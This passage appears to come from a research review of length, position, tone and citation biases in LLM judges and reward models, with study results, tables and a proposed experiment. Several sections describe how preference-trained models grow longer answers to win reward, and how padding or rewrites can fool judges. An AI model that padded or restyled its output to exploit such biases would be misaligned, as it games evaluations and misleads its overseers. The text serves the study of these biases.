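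They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Copying an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the longer version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although they had about as much information as the originals. When the prompt asked for more or less detail without otherwise affecting quality, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

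So even in 2024, this judge did not reward length alone, which fits GPT-4's success on the repeated lists in 2023. However, an invented detail can add as much entropy as a correct one, so a judge that rewards information without checking it can still make serious mistakes.

This happened with judges of answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a park's name. One answer correctly states that the picture does not show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly that the image showed no name when it was given the question directly.

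Zou and colleagues measured this "informativeness bias" as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o was 85.3% accurate when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% accurate when they preferred the less informative one, a difference of 59 points. The same calculation for longer and shorter answers gave a difference of only 33 points.

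Part of GPT-4o's 59-point difference may reflect a preference that people share, since they chose the more informative answer on 68% of the pairs. A judge that chose it at random, but just as often, would score 68% and 32%, a difference of only 36 points.

Controlling for length left much of the informativeness bias in place. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 points to 45, and three other judges still had biases of 34 to 40 points. A different remedy reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias by about as much. The judge first corrected both answers against the image and merged them into one text, then compared the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its bias towards longer answers fell from 33 points to 20 without any correction for length.

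### Do judges like length more than people do?

A judge meant to predict human preferences should favor length as much as people do. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made between pairs of conversations with human choices. The people tended to prefer the longer conversation. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, but often disagreed when they preferred the shorter one.

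The paper turns this difference into a measure based on accuracy parity, the idea that a judge should be equally accurate for two groups of cases:

V = P(judge disagrees | people preferred the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people preferred the longer)

If a judge disagrees with people on 50% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter text and 20% of the pairs where they preferred the longer one, V is 0.30. V is positive when the judge favors long texts and negative when it favors short ones. Saito and colleagues kept the sign because earlier work had found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred shorter summaries.

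V was 0.428 for GPT-3.5 and 0.328 for GPT-4, a much smaller advantage for GPT-4 than in the test with repeated lists. The comparison with people uses ordinary text, where longer versions may contain more information, so it tests a different kind of preference.

These values probably overstate how much more the judges liked length than people did. Suppose a person and a judge each independently choose the longer of two texts 60% of the time. The judge then disagrees with the person 60% of the time when the person chooses the shorter text, and 40% of the time when the person chooses the longer one. V is 0.20, even though both have the same preference for length. Each pair in the dataset had only one human label, so Saito and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real difference in preference.

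V can also miss a bias because, as Saito and colleagues point out, it records only which text is longer, not by how much. If a judge's agreement with people depends on the size of the length difference but not on its direction, V can be close to zero.

### How the regression can remove real quality

The length-controlled win rate has a similar weakness, because it attributes anything that varies with length to length itself. If a model writes longer answers to the questions where it has more to contribute, the regression may treat part of that contribution as length bias.

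Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing the corrected win rates with human preferences. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers, detailed answers, and detailed answers that were also relevant and logical. People and the judge compared these answers with the usual AlpacaEval baseline and with references of similar length, which GPT-4 had written in 200-word length ranges.

| Answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar length | Judge, similar length |
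|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

(Win rates in percent.)

With the usual baseline, the judge's raw win rates are within about 5 points of those from human raters, while its length-controlled win rates differ from them by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after it has influenced the judge's verdict is unreliable.

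But people's win rates with the usual baseline include their own reaction to length, which the regression is designed to remove. A fairer comparison is with people's choices between answers of similar length, where the differences are about 6, 2 and 10 points.

The bottom row is still evidence against the regression. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time even at similar length, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, about what it would be if the prompt had no effect. The regression apparently removed a real improvement. The size of the error is uncertain because the 200-word ranges match lengths only roughly, and GPT-4 may write worse answers when it has to reach a set length.

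Comparing answers of similar length can also show how much of a model's improvement comes from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested the open TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization. The optimization made answers about 40% longer and raised win rates against the usual baseline by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

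Both kinds of result also depend on the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large's win rate was 33% when GPT-4 Turbo judged, 28% when Claude 3 Opus judged and 46% when Mistral Large judged itself. All three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order, but a length coefficient estimated from one judge's verdicts may not apply to another's.

### What if the judge dislikes length?

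Dubois and colleagues designed the correction for a judge that favored long answers, but the 2026 judges penalize padding. The formula still works because φ can be negative. If two models are equally good and φ is −0.6, the model whose answer is one standard deviation longer wins 39% of the time before the correction and 50% after.

If a judge marks down a longer answer whose extra length does no harm, correcting for length removes a bias. But if the longer answer repeats itself and wastes the reader's time, the judge was right to mark it down, and the correction hides a fault. A developer could then pad a model's answers with little effect on its score.

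A judge may also reward useful detail on some questions and penalize repetition on others. These reactions could cancel out, leaving φ near zero, and the correction would then barely change the win rate. Saito and colleagues found a related problem in 2023. GPT-4's reaction to length followed a different curve on each of three writing tasks, and they concluded that correcting for length afterwards would be hard without knowing the curve for each prompt.

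The regression also corrects poorly for length when a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's. If the difference is two standard deviations on some questions and three on others, the length feature is 0.96 and 0.995 respectively, which is too close to constant for the regression to separate the effect of length from the model's overall strength. Because the penalty against cheating discourages large values of φ, most of the length effect ends up in the model term, which the correction doesn't remove. A model that pads every answer heavily would therefore keep most of the advantage or disadvantage that padding gives it, depending on whether the judge favors long answers.

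## How much of the remaining bias comes from preference training?

No study supports a numerical estimate of how much of the remaining bias comes from preference training. Preference training can create, weaken or reverse a bias toward longer answers. The clearest evidence is that reward models of the same size and accuracy, trained from versions of one language model, still differ greatly in how length affects their scores. The evidence for the chat models that serve as judges in 2026 is indirect, because outsiders do not have their training data. There is hardly any evidence on whether preference training contributes to position bias.

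### From labels to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the preference for longer answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training. Developers first train a reward model on pairs of answers labeled with the preferred one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score R so that σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ is the logistic function, matches the probability that answer 1 is preferred. Developers then train a language model to write answers that earn high scores.

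Of the three datasets in the study, only WebGPT contains direct comparisons by people. Stack's labels come from upvotes on technical answers. For RLCD, a language model was instructed to write better and worse answers. In all three, the longer answer won somewhat more than half the time.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Correlation of reward and length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
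|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

(The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt.)

A slight preference for longer answers in the training labels can become a strong one in a reward model's choices. Suppose a model learns only that the longer answer wins 56% of the time. It will score the longer answer about 0.24 higher, because σ(0.24) = 0.56, and picking the higher-scoring answer will then select the longer one every time. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

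The models learned this preference in the last stage of training, when their average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a longer target length. Models trained this way beat the starting model about as often as normally trained ones did (on WebGPT, for example, 56% against 58%). Model judges decided these comparisons, so the judges' own bias toward length may have raised the rule-trained models' scores. That bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the rule-trained model's answers also did better than the longest of eight answers from the starting model, even though those were longer.

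To test whether the labels caused the preference for length, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained new reward models from the same starting model. The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack. The WebGPT result means little because that reward model was barely better than chance. The Stack reward model was right 62% of the time, so it had learned something other than length.

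On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Perhaps the better answers in that dataset contain more detail, and a reward model that gives credit for detail will still score longer answers higher.

### How far preference models depart from people

A preference for length learned from people would be less of a problem if models held it no more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' preferences differ from people's for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both texts in each pair were rewritten so that the effects of rewriting itself would not distort the comparison. Three people judged each pair.

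The study covered four reward models and three chat models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They chose the wordier version in 60% of pairs and the version with lists in 90%. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the majority of people in 39% of cases. For the reward models, lists caused the least conflict, about 15%, because people liked them too. For the chat models, length and vagueness caused the most conflict.

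On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the size of the correlations. The difference in sign matters more, because people were slightly less likely to choose a response with one of these features, while the models were more likely to.

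All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer used lists, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The labels favored jargon only slightly, yet the reward models disagreed with people about jargon in more than half of the test pairs. This fits the amplification that Singhal and colleagues found for length, but a correlation does not show that these labels caused the preference.

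Retraining gives stronger evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which they had rewritten the losing answer to show one of the features, then trained the reward models further. The average gap between the models' and people's preference for the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, with almost no change in general accuracy. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for lists and flattery, because the models now chose answers with these features less often than people did. Preference data can therefore reduce a bias or overcorrect it.

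### Newer reward models that mark down wordiness

*One Bias After Another* has the most complete evidence of such overcorrection. It tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model's choice counted as correct if it scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

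The oldest model, from 2023, builds on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model. Of the four recent models, three belong to the Skywork series and share one training pipeline, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

| Reward model | Concise correct answer chosen | Wordy correct answer chosen | Difference, in points | Difference after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
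| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

DeBERTa clearly relies on length because it cannot tell the answers apart. When the answers were similar in length, it did no better than chance. The AllenAI model chose the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise, but did little better than chance when the same solution was wordy. An inability to recognize correct answers therefore cannot be the main cause of its reliance on length.

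Greater size did not reduce the bias in the two Skywork models from the Qwen3 family. The larger, about thirteen times the size of the smaller, penalized wordiness slightly more. *One Bias After Another* attributes this reversal of the older preference for long answers to developers, who selected training data to remove it. The paper did not test this explanation by retraining a model on different data.

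The paper also tried to remove the bias from inside each model. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last step calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy correct answers (h⁺) and over concise correct answers (h⁻), and took the direction from one average to the other:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), scaled to length 1

They then subtracted from every h the part that lies along p:

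h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The rest of the model stays the same, and no retraining is necessary.

The AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. So the model still had the information needed to recognize a correct answer, but its reaction to length had overridden it. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy answers fell to 46.6%, which confirms that it had relied only on length. The change for the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant.

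The direction may capture more than length, because a model that rewrites a solution to almost three times its length may also add mistakes or make it harder to follow. Tests on other material suggest that it does capture length. Among 64 answers to the same question from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, using directions calculated from separate AlpacaEval questions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

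On RewardBench 2, the rewards of all four newer models still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). This is consistent with their lower rewards for wordy solutions, because the correlations pool answers to different questions, and some questions need longer answers than others. The correlations among answers to a single question are much smaller, and they are a better measure of whether the models prefer longer answers.

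### The same starting model with different preference training

Comparing reward models that share a starting model shows how much preference training matters. In the mathematics test, the effect of wordiness differed by 17.5 points between the Skywork and AllenAI models based on Llama 3.1 8B. It differed by only 6.4 points between the two 8B Skywork models, which shared a training pipeline but started from Llama and Qwen.

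A second benchmark shows the same pattern. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, which tests 12 biases on pairs of answers with human preference labels. For verbosity bias, Gemini 2.0 Flash lengthened the worse answer and trimmed the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each altered pair, and the benchmark kept those where it still agreed with the human label. The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that the change makes wrong:

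bias sensitivity = (correct before, wrong after) / (correct before)

Dividing by the correct verdicts keeps ordinary mistakes out of the measure. The table shows the results for length.

| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Sensitivity to length |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 82.1% | 31.8% |
| AllenAI reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 84.5% | 38.2% |
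| AllenAI reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, after reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 30.8% |
| Skywork reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, older data | 80.4% | 22.2% |
| Skywork reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, newer data | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Skywork reward model from Qwen3 8B, newer data | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B as an ordinary judge | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% |
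| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% |

The second and fifth rows are the strongest evidence for a learned length bias. Both reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B and were equally accurate before the change, but one was more than twice as sensitive to length. Differences in size or general ability to tell answers apart cannot easily explain this, and neither can chance, given about 245 correct verdicts for each model. The two training recipes differ in more than their data, so the labels may not be the whole cause. Zhou and colleagues credit the larger and better-filtered data behind the newer Skywork models.

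Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were also about equally accurate but differed by 19 points. They come from different companies, so they differ in more than preference training. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three judges but none in a Skywork model, and suggests that differences in training may be the reason.

The top three rows test whether the starting model's earlier training affects how sensitive the reward model is to length. The base version has had no preference training, and the other two have been trained further as chat models. If that further training left a lasting bias toward length, the reward models built from those two should be more sensitive to length than the one built from the base version. The chat version's reward model was somewhat more sensitive and the third version's was slightly less, but differences of this size could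 be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether all three reward models were trained on the same preference data. If they were, that training seems to have mattered more than the starting model's earlier training.

Qwen3 8B's sensitivity was 41% as an ordinary judge and 12.5% after it was turned into a reward model. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but Qwen3 8B had already had chat training, and the task also changed. The ordinary judge compares two answers and writes a verdict, while the reward model scores one answer at a time.

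Like CALM's verbosity test, JudgeBiasBench always lengthens the worse answer, so it cannot detect a bias against length. The low figures for the newer Skywork models may therefore come partly from the bias against wordiness that they showed on mathematics problems. The AllenAI model marked wordy mathematics solutions down most heavily, yet it often switched to longer, worse answers on JudgeBiasBench. A single reward model's length bias can therefore change direction with the kind of question or the kind of text added.

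Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges acquire such preferences in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, but their experiments don't test this. None of these studies compares a base model with its preference-trained version as judges of the same pairs. *One Bias After Another* says it did not examine how far base models pick up biases during this training.

### Tone and citations

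If 2026 judges have learned to favor certain presentations, features other than length should sway them too. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone and citations affect the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. In the tone test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In the citation test, it invented a book, web page or quotation to support one of the answers.

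| Judge | Tone, on either answer | Citation on the better answer | Citation on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 29 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 31 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 29 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 26 | 12 |

(Excess, in percentage points.)

The judges are probably biased against both emotional tone and citations. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A citation on the better answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and a citation on the worse answer raised it to 81%. The language models of 2026 tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the decision models, so they are probably biased in the same direction.

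This dislike also explains why tone and citations look nearly harmless in JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark adds them to the worse answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then changed only 5.5% of its correct verdicts for tone and 3.1% for citations.

The 2026 judges were nearly always right on these mathematics and science pairs before the rewrite, so an inability to tell the answers apart is a poor explanation for the tone results. Unlike most other changes to a prompt, an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer also reversed a decision model's high-confidence verdicts.

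The remaining explanations are that the judges learned a taste or that the changes made the answers worse, and the second is plausible for many of these items. One invented quotation has Nelson Mandela remarking in 1994 that a bird leaves its nest, and a judge would be right to distrust an answer containing it. One rewritten solution begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which most readers would find worse than a polite version. As with padding, rewriting the better answer can also remove the clarity that made it better.

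The pattern of reversals also fits this. Lukassen and colleagues estimate that the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in whether a language model reverses its verdict after a change of tone. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. If each company's training had produced different preferences, the judges should differ more in which rewrites reverse their verdicts. However, companies may train on similar data, and preferences shared across their models would also produce reversals on the same prompts.

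*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Models scored single answers from 1 to 10, and human raters confirmed that changes to tone and length had preserved the answers' quality. An unfavorable change of tone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.07 points on average. This supports the view that the rewrites in the CALM tests altered more than tone, but the comparison is loose because Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and CALM's angry or fearful rewrites may be stronger than the changes Xu and colleagues made.

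Two typed decision models made by further training Qwen3.8-27B reacted to tone nearly as strongly as Qwen did, with an excess of 29 points each, compared with 35 for Qwen. Their excess for a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer was much larger, at 26 and 27 points, compared with 6 for Qwen. Later training, or another change made in the conversion, can therefore strengthen one bias while leaving another almost unchanged.

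### Directions inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for biases in the internal activity of three judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Their method resembles the one in *One Bias After Another*, but it adds a direction as well as removing it. They compared a judge's internal state h on original and altered versions of an answer, found the direction v in which the alteration moved it, and then shifted the state by hand:

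h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the judge score an unaltered answer as if it contained the biasing feature, and a negative α brought an altered answer's score back near its original level. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed the scores at most a tenth as much. Using the direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of using the matching direction, so the biases are partly separate inside the model.

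The directions also helped predict which answers the judge would score lower after an alteration. Xu and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers, one whose score had dropped and one whose score had not. A simple predictor ranked the two correctly 82% of the time on question types it had not seen, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

These results show that the biases have identifiable causes inside a judge and are not just random guesses on hard cases. They provide little evidence about verbosity bias, because adding a few phrases to an answer raised Llama's score by only about 0.16 points on average, and the shifting experiments covered three representative biases out of seven. They also don't show where a direction came from. Pretraining could have produced it, and preference training could have made the judge's score depend on it more strongly. Finding the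 same direction in a base model and its preference-trained version, and measuring its effect in each, would help separate these effects.

### Position bias and preference training

A reward model scores each answer separately, but the order of options listed in a question can still affect its scores. *One Bias After Another* tested this with questions such as "The answer is either w, x, y, or z" and had reward models score each option as a reply. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the four newer models were more accurate when it came first.

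On mathematics questions, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 18 and 24 points for the two models based on Llama, but 4 and 8 points for the two based on Qwen. The Llama models had different preference training, so their similarly large gaps are evidence that position bias depends more on the starting model than verbosity bias does. The evidence is weak because the other three sets of questions showed no such grouping.

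The training experiments on swapped pairs show that preference training can reduce order effects in judges that compare two answers, but they don't show that preference training caused those effects.

### Why there is no single share, and how to measure one

The balancing experiment by Singhal and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much of the bias comes from preference training. Balancing the labels removed all of the correlation between reward and length on Stack, but only about 7% of it on RLCD. Both figures are for reward models from 2023, and they are too far apart for their average to be meaningful.

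The question itself also has a problem. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a judge's verdict depends on the interaction between its sensitivity to quality, γ, and its pull towards longer answers, β_len. Suppose the shorter answer is better by one unit, and the bias is the increase in wrong verdicts caused by the extra length.

| Sensitivity γ | Pull β_len | Wrong without the pull | Wrong with the pull | Bias, in points |
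|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 12% | 7 |

Removing the pull from the less sensitive judge would remove all 23 points of bias. Tripling its sensitivity with the pull unchanged would remove 16 points, or 69%. These shares add up to 169%, so the bias can't be split into a percentage for each cause.

A more useful question is how much of the pull itself comes from preference training. An experiment could answer it as follows:

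1. Take an open base model and teach it only the format of judging, with examples in which the winner is equally often longer or shorter, and first or second.
2. Make several copies and train each on the same number of preference pairs. One copy gets ordinary labels, one gets pairs balanced for length and order, and one gets pairs in which shorter answers win as often as longer ones do in the ordinary data.
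3. Have the copies, and the model from before preference training, judge the same new pairs in both orders, with padding on each answer in turn.
4. Have people rate the padded answers, so that a real loss of quality does not count as bias.
5. Estimate γ, β_pos and β_len for every copy, and repeat the experiment with larger models.

If β_len were 0.2 before preference training and 1.0 after training on ordinary labels, preference training would account for 80% of the final length bias. The balanced copy would show how much of that 80% comes from length bias in the labels. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether a more capable model learns a weaker length bias from the same data, or learns the same bias but has fewer close pairs on which it decides the verdict.

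Even with this design, researchers could mistakenly attribute to pretraining a preference that began in the preference training of earlier models. A recent base model's pretraining data may include many model-written answers and verdicts, and the model could have learned part of the preference from them.
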